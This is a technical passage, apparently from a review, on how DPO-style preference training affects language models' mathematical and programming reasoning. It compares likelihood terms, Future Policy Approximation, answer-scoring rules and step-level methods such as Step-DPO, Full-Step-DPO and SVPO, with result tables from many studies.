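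For all three models, DPO with the likelihood term scored between SFT and plain DPO. The term is a form of SFT, so it may have pulled each score towards the SFT result. On Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT scored seven points lower than DPO, and adding the term lowered accuracy. In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, SFT on the chosen solutions scored higher than DPO, and the combination beat both. The term seems most useful where imitating the correct solutions already helps.

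The worst failure was DPO-Positive on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which lost 4.6 points on average and fell from 43.2 to 33.3 on MATH-500. Plain DPO had not hurt this model. The gradient entanglement formula may explain the difference. With $\lambda = 50$ and a beta of 0.1, the values used for Qwen3-4B-Base, the push towards a chosen solution that has fallen below its reference probability is about 500 times as strong as the push away from the rejected one. Almost any similarity between the two would then make the rejected one more likely too. Oh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their published search over strengths covers only Qwen3-4B-Base, so an unsuitable setting may have contributed to the Llama result.

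### Judging each response separately

KTO and NCA do not compare the two responses of a pair, and so avoid the problem differently. In the version of KTO that Oh and colleagues used, the loss for a response $y$ is $1 - v(y)$, where

$$v(y) = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(\log\rho(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \log\rho(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

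The baseline $z_0$ is the average log-ratio over the dataset. With $z_0$ fixed, the penalty on a wrong solution fades once its log-ratio is far below $z_0$, regardless of the log-ratio of the correct solution in the same pair. In DPO, the penalty continues as long as the margin is small, even if both solutions have become very unlikely. NCA treats the problem as classification and, according to Guo and colleagues, captures how desirable each labelled response is.

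The Eurus results favoured these methods. Yuan and colleagues also tested whether absolute scores matter in a separate reward model, which judges solutions rather than writes them. Adding a term that independently raises the score of correct solutions and lowers the score of wrong ones increased the reward model's accuracy on reasoning comparisons from 77.5% to 87.0%.

KTO's advantage over DPO was less clear in the newer comparison by Oh and colleagues. KTO beat DPO by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but trailed it by 1.6 on Qwen3-4B-Base and by 0.3 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Eurus was trained on solutions that other models wrote, while Oh and colleagues trained each model on its own solutions. DPO may have done less damage with a model's own solutions, because squeezing is weaker when the model gives the rejected solutions a high probability.

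Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the part of the DPO loss that keeps the model close to the reference. They show that the full loss has a term that raises or lowers each response's probability individually and a regulariser that should cover all possible responses. But DPO computes the regulariser only on the labelled pairs, where it again depends only on the difference between the two responses. Their method, PRO, treats all unlabelled responses as one additional response and includes it in the regulariser. At the optimum, if one exists, preferred responses then gain probability relative to all responses outside the dataset.

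### Damping penalties before they do harm

Future Policy Approximation (FPA) is the remedy by which Oh and colleagues stabilised reinforcement learning on fixed solutions. Without it, each solution, with its reward $R$ of +1 or −1, contributes the update

$$\frac{R}{|y|}\;\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The middle factor is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It weakens the penalty on a wrong solution as that solution becomes unlikely, but this may come too late, after the penalty has already lowered tokens that right solutions also need. FPA replaces the current probability in this factor with a forecast, which it obtains by extending the change since the start of training:

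$$\hat\pi(y_t) \propto \pi_\theta(y_t)^{1+\lambda}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)^{-\lambda}$$

Suppose a token's probability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, and that of the only alternative has risen from 0.2 to 0.4. With $\lambda = 2$, the forecast is proportional to 0.6³/0.8² = 0.34 for the token and 0.4³/0.2² = 1.6 for the alternative, so the token's forecast probability is 0.17. If the whole solution behaved like this, its penalty would have a weight of 0.17 instead of 0.6. The forecasts can be accurate. Extrapolating the change over the first 5,000 steps gave a KL divergence of 0.67 between the forecast model and the real one at 20,000 steps, compared with 12.69 without extrapolation.

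FPA had the best average for all three models, although the gain on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was small. Over three random seeds on Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 50.9, compared with 47.0 for DPO. Correct solutions also kept most of their probability during training.

Halving the penalty for wrong solutions, to a reward of −0.5, lowered the average from 46.3 to 45.1, and adding a KL penalty raised it only to 48.4. Using the forecast only for wrong solutions gave an average of 47.9, but using it only for correct solutions made the average collapse to 18.6. Correct solutions were losing probability in that run, so the forecast predicted a further fall and weakened the updates that should have supported them.

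FPA's advantage over DPO was smaller in programming. Over three seeds, training on competition problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on three programming tests from 32.0 to 40.2 with DPO and 41.6 with FPA. DPO had improved the model, so there was no loss for FPA to repair. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 23.3 to 26.1 with DPO and 27.4 with FPA.

These gains came from one weight per solution, with no information about which step was wrong. FPA also raised the average from 44.8 to 47.3 when Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on an existing dataset of preferences between single steps. Right and wrong steps can share many tokens too, so labelling single steps doesn't remove all the interference.

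## Losses caused by preference data and answer format

Poor credit assignment and likelihood displacement are faults of the loss function. Even if the loss assigned credit perfectly, a benchmark score could still fall because the model words its final answers differently after training, or because the preference pairs reward something other than correct reasoning.

### Strict and flexible scoring

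The reference solutions in GSM8K end with a marker followed by the final number. Strict matching counts a response as correct only if it gives the right number in the prescribed form. Flexible extraction ignores the marker and usually takes the last number in the response.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) applied both rules to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct model before and after further training on GSM8K problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

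| Further training | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.69 | 62.93 |
| SFT | 18.04 | 44.28 |
| DPO | 16.45 | 42.91 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 40.56 |

The starting model usually found the right number but wrote it in the wrong form, which lowered its score under strict matching by 52 points. DPO raised the strict score by 6 points but lowered the flexible score by 20, so the same run could be reported as an improvement or a serious loss. SFT lowered the flexible score by almost as much without using rejected responses, so penalties on correct steps cannot explain most of the drop.

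Flexible extraction can also mark correct answers wrong. The 7B model trained with SimPO scored 85.8 under strict matching and 81.0 under flexible extraction. On at least 4.8% of the problems, flexible extraction must have picked a wrong number from a response that stated the right one, perhaps because the model kept writing after its answer. Some of the 20-point drop at 3B could have the same cause.

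### Rankings that reverse with model size

Li mainly aimed to compare training methods under equal conditions, using one codebase, one model family and one set of training problems for about 240 runs. The preference methods trained on pairs drawn from the models' own responses to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, while SFT trained on the reference solutions. The table shows strict GSM8K accuracy.

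| Further training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

DPO raised the strict score by 4 to 18 points at every model size. SimPO was the worst method up to 3B but the best at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7B runs also differed in using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, but LoRA made little difference when Li tried it at 3B.

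Answer format accounts for much of the reversal. Under flexible extraction, the 7B methods rank in the order DPO (85.0), IPO (83.1), KTO (82.5), SimPO (81.0) and SFT (80.3). SimPO drops from first place to fourth, and the gap between the best and worst methods halves. Each 7B result is also effectively from a single run, because a software fault made runs with different random seeds identical. Li corrected this only for the 1.5B and 3B models.

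The differences between methods nearly disappeared on other tests. On MATH, five of the 1.5B models scored between 26.5 and 27.0, although their GSM8K scores spanned 19 points. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training, especially where the answer format affects the score. Li reports no MATH score for the starting model, so the results don't show whether the GSM8K training improved or harmed mathematical reasoning in general.

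### Twenty variants of DPO

Li also trained the 1.5B model with 20 preference losses, using five seeds for each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. ORPO scored highest, 4.1 points above DPO, followed by DPO-Positive at 3.9 points above. Neither gain was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold to allow for 19 comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

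The experiment is too small to support Li's conclusion that changing the loss function brings negligible gains. DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, so a variant would have needed to beat DPO by about six points to pass the corrected threshold. ORPO and DPO-Positive both include a term that supports the chosen response, and this anchoring could still bring a moderate benefit.

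SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. With a beta of 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5, the average log-probability per token must differ by 5 between the two responses to reach that margin. This is a probability ratio of about 150 per token, so the loss probably kept pushing the responses apart throughout training.

All 20 losses use a single label for each response, so the null result is little evidence of whether labels for individual steps or tokens would help.

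### Selective damage on structured tasks

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, studied a narrower setting with more careful statistics. Yuan trained eight copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each with a different seed, using a length-normalised DPO loss with an SFT term on the chosen response. All the tasks concerned company filings. The extraction task asked for three fields from a passage, the JSON task for a correctly formed call to a software tool, and the routing task for one of five labels for how to handle a query.

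Yuan used equivalence tests to check whether abilities survived training. An ordinary significance test cannot show this, because a small experiment may miss a real loss. Yuan counted an ability as preserved only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lay within five points of zero, and fixed the five-point limit before running six of the eight seeds.

| Task | Before | After | Change | Preserved within 5 points? |
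|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | yes |
| JSON | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | not shown |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | no |

For the JSON task, one of the two confidence intervals reached −5.31, just beyond the limit.

At least 96% of the final margin came from making the rejected responses less likely, while the chosen ones kept roughly their original probability. With a beta of 0.5, the margin of about 7 means that a typical rejected token became roughly a million times less likely. The SFT term appears to have kept the chosen responses from becoming much less likely, yet routing still lost 30 points. Preventing likelihood displacement on the training pairs therefore does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities.

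The training pairs contained no routing answers, so the loss never directly penalised a correct routing label. In about two thirds of the pairs, the chosen response was a long analytical answer, whereas a routing answer is just a label. Yuan suggests that routing declined most because its format differed most from these long answers. Three tasks are too few to establish that, and without a run that omits the SFT term, it is unclear which part of the loss caused the decline.

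At the end of training, 10.6% of the routing outputs were not valid labels and another 25.8% were valid but wrong, so more lenient scoring would not have fixed the result. Invalid outputs had been more common earlier in training, at 19.6%, and included invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2".

On extraction, by contrast, strict scoring made average accuracy appear to fall to 61.6% partway through training. Many models had begun to write "Item 1" where the reference answer was "1", or the reverse. When the scoring program treated the two as equal, accuracy was 98.8%.

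The study tested one small model, trained on synthetic preferences with updates to 0.034% of its parameters, and included no mathematics or programming. It shows that preference training can cause selective damage and that a scoring rule can easily create the appearance of such damage, but it does not estimate how much reasoning ability other models lose.

### Chat preferences and correctness labels

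Most of the large GSM8K drops reported in 2024 followed training on general chat preferences. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on such preferences with training it on correctness labels.

Both kinds of training used online DPO, in which the current model generates new responses at every step. For chat, a reward model scored the responses to real user requests, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. For mathematics, a checker compared each final answer with a reference, and a random correct response and a random wrong one formed a pair. Arena-Hard, the last column, is a set of difficult chat requests, and an AI judge rates the answers.

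| Training prompts | MATH-500 | AMC23 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.8 |
| mathematics | 58.7 | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| chat | 35.0 | 15.0 | 50.4 |
| chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 62.3 |
| mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 61.2 |
| both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 57.1 |

The model's MATH-500 score fell 12 points after chat training and rose 11 points after mathematics training. Every run used the DPO loss with one label per response, so sequence-level labels alone cannot explain the difference.

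Beta also differed, at 0.01 for chat and 0.1 for mathematics, and the lower value let the chat model move further from its starting point. However, the run on both kinds of prompt also used a beta of 0.01 and scored 57.3, so a low beta is not enough to cause the loss. The difference more likely comes from the prompts and from what the reward model scored highly, which included longer answers.

The last row also suggests a remedy that needs no step labels. Mixing in mathematics problems with checked answers prevented the loss and improved chat more than chat training alone did. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that the chat tests contain mathematics and programming questions. They did not separate wrong answers from answers that the checker could not read, so some of the 12-point loss may be due to format.

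### Fixed and fresh samples

Eurus-7B's programming scores fell even though its training labels had been checked, but its training pairs came from other models and did not change during training. Lanchantin and colleagues tested how much fresh samples matter by varying how often they updated the model that generated the training responses with the latest parameters.

| Training on mathematics | Update of the generating model | MATH-500 | NuminaMath |
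|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| semi-online DPO | every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| online DPO | every step | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | every step | 58.1 | 38.8 |

Offline DPO improved the model even though it used only responses the starting model had written in advance. Using fresher samples added about five points on MATH-500, and refreshing them every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step. GRPO and online DPO performed similarly. The standard errors on MATH-500 are 1.1 to 1.3 points, so the small differences among the last four rows mean little.

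The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of freshness, because the online and semi-online DPO runs also updated the reference model, while the offline run kept it fixed. Updating the reference lets the model move further from its starting point overall, but it also stabilised training. In an online run without these updates, responses became extremely short and performance fell.

Adding a likelihood term to the online and semi-online runs did not help. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the chosen responses had not lost much probability. The likelihood term may therefore help mainly when the preference pairs are stale or come from another model.

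Li found a larger advantage for fresh samples on GSM8K with 1.5B-parameter models, where a version of GRPO scored 58.0 and offline DPO scored 49.1. On MATH, which is harder, the same two models differed by less than a tenth of a point.

### Near misses as rejected solutions

Rejected solutions that are almost entirely right put the most correct steps at risk. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) trained on such solutions in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*. They started from three 1.5B Qwen2.5 models and compared two ways of choosing pairs for DPO. The first method paired random correct and wrong solutions, judged by the final answer. The second used an automatic verifier to find convincing solutions with a specific flaw, such as a missing step or a contradiction, and gave the more informative pairs up to twice the average weight.

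In one example, the rejected solution works out a discounted price correctly over four steps, then subtracts the undiscounted price in the fifth.

| Starting model | Test | Before | Random pairs | Near-miss pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| Instruct | GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| SFT on mathematics | MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| SFT on mathematics | GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
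| Math-Instruct | MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Math-Instruct | GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

Random pairs lowered the MATH score of all three models by about a point, while near misses raised it by 1.5 to 1.9 points. The number of training steps and the other optimisation settings were the same.

Lu and colleagues blame noise in the random pairs. A solution may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, or a single slip may spoil an otherwise sound solution. The second point is the credit assignment argument, and it fits their results poorly. Their near misses were each mostly sound with one decisive flaw, and accuracy rose even though DPO still penalised each solution as a whole. The better results more likely come from pairs whose differences are informative, or from removing solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

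The experiment changed both the choice of pairs and their weights, so it cannot show which change helped. The paper is also unclear about which model generated the candidate solutions. It describes them in one place as samples from the model being trained and in another as samples from a larger 7B model.

### OLMo 3's preference stage

Larger recent models are a harder test of the view that rejected responses must be wrong or must come from the model being trained. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the preference stage for one family of open models. For the reasoning version, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, and nobody checked which answers were correct. The method, called delta learning, assumes that a consistent difference in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either.

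The table compares DPO on these pairs with further SFT on the chosen responses, starting from a development version of the 7B model.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting SFT checkpoint | 71.0 | 58.8 | 88.1 | 67.0 | 70.3 |
| more SFT on chosen responses | 61.0 | 52.8 | 83.4 | 55.1 | 64.5 |
| DPO | 75.7 | 66.3 | 91.5 | 72.6 | 72.9 |

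Training the model to imitate the chosen responses made it worse on every test, probably because it had already learned from better material. Training it with DPO to prefer the same responses over weaker ones from a small model improved its mathematics and programming, despite two drawbacks. The small model must have solved some of the training problems, so DPO was penalising correct steps and sometimes entirely correct solutions. Its responses were also unlike those the model being trained would write, which should have made squeezing worse.

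DPO also improved pass@k on AIME for up to 32 attempts, so the gain did not come only from making already likely answers more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reached an average of 74.1 when started from the DPO model and 71.9 when started from the SFT checkpoint, with a single run of each.

The final models show a few small losses. DPO lowered the 7B reasoning model's MATH score from 94.4 to 92.4. In the 7B version that answers without long reasoning, DPO raised MATH from 65.1 to 79.6 but lowered LiveCodeBench from 20.0 to 18.8. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OLMo 3's DPO data consisted of 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. Because the data were mixed, it is hard to link the drop in the programming score to any one source.

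OLMo 3's developers searched over learning rates and dataset sizes, chose the checkpoints that scored best on their test suite, and stressed that stopping early was important. Their results show that DPO on whole responses can improve a strong reasoning model, but a less careful run might have lowered its scores.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using OLMo 3's reasoning pairs for DPO on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Accuracy fell below that of the SFT checkpoint, although the same recipe had not harmed an ordinary model. The developers then switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks, because these were set for much higher learning rates. DPO then preserved reasoning, with the same pairs and the same level of labelling.

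*GroupDPO* (2026) reports training an OLMo 3 7B SFT checkpoint with a loss that compares groups of eight responses. Without a likelihood term, and with a beta of 2, the model scored 74.2 on MATH-500 after 200 steps and 0 after 1,139. With the term, it scored 87.4 after 500 steps and 85.8 after 1,139. The result of comparing methods at a single training step could therefore depend heavily on which step is chosen.

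### A fair test of the credit hypothesis

An experiment can test whether finer credit assignment prevents a loss of ability only if it changes where the penalty falls and nothing else. All runs would start from the same checkpoint and use the same preference pairs, learning rate, number of steps, likelihood term and treatment of the reference model. Beta needs more care because a loss function that covers fewer tokens produces a smaller margin at the same beta.

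Penalising only the tokens of the first wrong step might preserve more ability than ordinary DPO simply because it changes the model less. A control run should therefore penalise a random stretch of the same length in each rejected solution, with the total size of the updates matched. If penalising the true error locations works better than penalising random ones, the locations themselves are useful.

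Step-level labels also add information that ordinary DPO lacks. The near-miss experiment used such information, from a verifier, only to select and weight whole solutions, and that was enough to turn a loss on MATH into a gain. Before crediting an improvement to finer penalties, researchers should compare it with a sequence-level run that also uses the error labels.

Another useful baseline is extra SFT with the same computing budget as the preference training. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve problems by writing logical formulas for a solver program. DPO on whole solutions improved average accuracy over SFT at three model sizes, for example from 96.0% to 97.0% at 4B. But on five hard tests, extra SFT with the same amount of computation reached 59.1%, almost matching DPO's 60.3%. Comparing DPO only with the starting checkpoint would have overstated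 the benefit of the preference loss.

The same experiment should be run both on a fixed dataset and on newly sampled solutions, because averaging over new solutions may already correct much of the error in how tokens are penalised. The evaluation should include problems unlike those in training, score answers under both strict and flexible rules, and count the answers that the scorer cannot parse.

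A study needs about 20 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference if scores vary between seeds as much as DPO's did in Li's five-seed experiment. A claim that two methods perform equally well needs an equivalence test, with the largest difference that counts as equivalent fixed in advance.

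## Preference pairs over single reasoning steps

Step-level preference optimisation compares two candidates for the next step of a solution instead of two whole solutions. The correct steps before a mistake become part of the prompt, so the loss does not penalise them. These methods also change the training data, which makes it hard to tell how much of any gain comes from better credit assignment.

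### How Step-DPO builds a pair

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, introduced the best-known version. It works as follows:

1. The SFT checkpoint solves mathematics problems with known answers. Each response has to begin with "Step 1:", which makes the model number its steps. Only solutions with a wrong final answer go on to the next stage.
2. A person or GPT-4 reads each wrong solution from the start and marks the first incorrect step, $s_l$. The steps before it form a correct prefix $p$.
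3. The same checkpoint continues from $p$ several times. In a continuation that reaches the right answer, the first new step becomes the chosen step $s_w$. A right answer can follow a faulty step, so a person or GPT-4 may check $s_w$ as well.
4. Training applies the DPO loss to the two steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w\mid x,p)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l\mid x,p)}\right)\right]$$

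In one of their examples, the model has correctly reduced a problem to finding the smallest positive number that differs from −2505 by a multiple of 12. The rejected step adds 12 repeatedly and gets −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30. The chosen step divides by 12 and uses the remainder to get 3, the right answer. The plan in the rejected step was sound, because the correct sum is 15, and subtracting 12 from that gives 3. The only mistake is "30", but the loss penalises the whole step, including the plan, so the credit assignment problem remains within the step.

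### Results in 2024

Lai and colleagues collected about 10,000 pairs and trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. These models are now old.

| Starting model | MATH: before | after | GSM8K: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, SFT | 54.8 | 55.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, SFT | 52.9 | 54.1 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen1.5-32B, SFT | 54.9 | 56.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3-70B, SFT | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
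| Qwen2-72B, SFT | 61.7 | 64.7 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4 | 70.8 | 92.4 | 94.0 |

MATH scores rose by 1 to 3 points, and the larger SFT models gained more. A MATH score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the one-point gains at 7B could partly be due to chance. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 72B SFT model went from one correct answer to three, and the Instruct model went from five to four.

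The comparison with ordinary DPO is more relevant. With 5,000 pairs, DPO raised the 7B model's MATH score from 54.8 to 55.0 and Step-DPO raised it to 55.8. For the 72B model, DPO raised the score from 61.7 to 62.5 and Step-DPO raised it to 64.1. Step-DPO was better at both sizes, but DPO had not lowered either score, so the experiment does not show that step-level pairs can repair a loss.

The source of the chosen step mattered almost as much as whether the pairs compared single steps or whole answers. When GPT-4 wrote the chosen steps instead of the 7B model being trained, Step-DPO scored 55.1, barely above ordinary DPO. Lai and colleagues explain that the model gives GPT-4's wording a low probability and has trouble learning to raise it.

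### Three possible sources of the gain

Lai and colleagues argue that rejecting a whole solution also discards its correct early steps. But the gradient terms for an identical opening already cancel in ordinary DPO, so moving that opening into the prompt changes nothing by itself. Suppose two solutions share the prefix $p$, differ in the next step, and then continue with $c_w$ and $c_l$. With $\rho$ again the ratio of trained to reference probability, given the preceding text, the ordinary DPO margin is

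$$m_{\mathrm{DPO}} = m_{\mathrm{step}} + \beta\log\rho(c_w) - \beta\log\rho(c_l)$$

Step-DPO keeps only $m_{\mathrm{step}}$. Any advantage over ordinary DPO must therefore come from pairing the responses at the same point, dropping the text after the error, or using better data.

Pairing at the same point keeps more of the rejected solution's correct steps in the shared opening, where they are not penalised. Dropping the text after the error avoids penalising steps that correctly process a wrong number, such as "46 ÷ 2 = 23" in the pens example. It also removes any identical wording after the error, which could help by reducing likelihood displacement even if credit assignment were not the problem. Error labels and checked corrections also provide information that ordinary pairs lack.

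The main variants differ in which of these they change.

| Method | Chosen text | Rejected text | Same opening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | whole correct solution | whole wrong solution | rarely |
| Step-DPO | one correct step | first wrong step | yes |
| Step-Controlled DPO | rest of a correct solution | rest of a wrong solution | yes |
| Full-Step-DPO | whole solution, weighted by step | whole solution, weighted by step | not required |
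| SVPO | step with the higher estimated value | step with the lower estimated value | yes |
| Per-step DPO (Setlur and colleagues) | whole correct solution | wrong solution, cut after its worst step | not required |

Surveys do not always make these distinctions. The method of Pang and colleagues labels whole solutions by their final answers, but *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as penalising incorrect intermediate steps.

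A direct test would train on Step-DPO's pairs twice, once with the full continuations and once without. The published comparisons only approximate this.

### Errors created from a chosen step on

*Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to isolating the effect of pairing responses that branch from the same point in a solution. It keeps the first few steps of a correct solution and has the model write the rest at a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 per step up to 1.4, because a constantly high temperature produced garbled text. The model keeps sampling until a continuation ends in a wrong answer. That continuation becomes the rejected response, and the rest of the original solution becomes the chosen one.

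This procedure doesn't require anyone to find the error, but it establishes only that the error comes after the branching point, possibly several steps later. The loss includes both continuations in full.

Training mixes these pairs with ordinary ones. As a control, Lu and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on about the same total number of pairs. The table shows MATH accuracy.

| Starting model | SFT | DPO | DPO, equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
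|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, tuned on text and code | 43.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 42.9 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 55.8 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

Step-Controlled DPO beat the equal-data control in every comparison, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. The largest gap, on MathCoder, arose partly because adding more ordinary pairs made that model worse. Step-Controlled DPO beat the better of MathCoder's two DPO runs by only 0.4 points. The results have no error bars, but the direction is consistent, and the pattern is the same on GSM8K.

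The loss here is equivalent to ordinary DPO because masking a shared opening has no effect. Pairing at a common point therefore seems to bring a small benefit even when all the text after the error is kept. The high temperature is a confounder because it also changes the wrong solutions.

Lu and colleagues also coloured the tokens of several wrong solutions by implicit reward, and report that their model highlights the errors while the DPO model does not. According to their key, darker tokens have a higher reward, which would mean that training made the highlighted errors more likely, so the key is probably reversed. Either way, a few selected examples are weak evidence of better credit assignment.

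The method worked on solutions that alternate between explanation and Python code, but Lu and colleagues say it is not very effective on pure code. The other experiments in this section tested only mathematics and a graph puzzle, so they reveal little about lost programming ability.

### A weight for every step

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO ignores every step except one. They also describe it as closer to a way of constructing data than a new loss. Their own loss keeps both solutions whole and multiplies the gradient of each step by a weight. If a process reward model gives step $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1, the weights in the chosen and rejected solutions are

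$$\alpha_i^{w}=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}},\qquad \alpha_i^{l}=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

Steps that look right get more of the reward in the chosen solution, and steps that look wrong get more of the penalty in the rejected one.

The table compares this method with DPO and Step-DPO on four models.

| Starting model | Test | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
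|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| | GSM8K | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | MATH | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| | GSM8K | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, SFT | MATH | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| | GSM8K | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, SFT | MATH | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| | GSM8K | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |

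Here DPO seriously damaged three models, and the two step-level methods mostly avoided the damage. This looks like the best evidence in this section that finer signals prevent a loss, but a sequence-level label alone does not cause the collapse. Lai and colleagues had trained the same Qwen2-7B checkpoint with DPO, and its MATH score rose slightly. The DPO runs here used different pairs and apparently a much lower beta than theirs (0.05 instead of 0.4), which left the model freer to move away from the reference.

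The weights are also surprisingly even. Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, so no step can have more than $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times the weight of another. If the four steps of the pens solution scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, their shares of the penalty would be 20%, 21%, 30% and 30%. The correct first step would still be penalised two thirds as much as the mistake.

The weights in each solution also sum to 1, whereas DPO gives every step a weight of 1. For a solution with six steps, this cuts the average weight to a sixth. Xu and colleagues say that their method becomes ordinary DPO as $\gamma$ approaches zero, but the weights then approach one over the number of steps, so the updates are smaller than DPO's. These smaller updates may account for part of the protection. In their sweep over $\gamma$ on MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a moderate value worked best, which suggests that the step scores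 help somewhat, but a control with uniform weights on the Qwen2 model would be more informative.

When Xu and colleagues tested Step-DPO, they found smaller gains than the original paper reported, mostly about one point. On two harder test sets, GaoKao2023 and OCWCourses, it lowered five of eight scores and raised two. For the Mistral and Llama models, they used the public Step-DPO dataset, whose steps those models had not generated. Lai and colleagues had found that using a model's own steps matters. The two harder test sets are also small, with 385 and 272 problems.

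### Step pairs from tree search

*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (SVPO; Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the human or GPT-4 labeller with a tree search. Each node in the tree is a partial solution, and each branch is a possible next step. The search repeatedly picks a promising partial solution, has the model sample several next steps, and looks one step ahead. A finished solution scores +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the search averages these scores into the values of the steps that led to it. Two steps from the same node then form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring step as the chosen one.

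The SVPO loss applies DPO to these pairs and trains a value model, a single layer attached to the language model, to score partial solutions. A regulariser keeps the implicit reward margin close to the difference between the value model's scores for the two steps. The table shows results for DeepSeekMath-7B, which could run Python code while solving problems.

| Test | SFT | DPO on whole solutions | SVPO without regulariser | SVPO |
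|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.7 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| MATH | 56.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| GaoKao2023 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 47.1 |
| OCWCourses | 27.5 | 28.3 | 32.1 | 34.2 |

About half of SVPO's advantage over DPO on MATH disappears without the regulariser, so the step pairs alone do not explain the advantage. They may still account for the remaining 1.2 points, which is similar to the differences in the other studies. On Llama-3-8B, SVPO raised MATH from 46.5 to 48.8. Chen and colleagues also found that the trained model ranked step pairs from its training problems very accurately but did poorly on pairs from new problems, a sign of overfitting.

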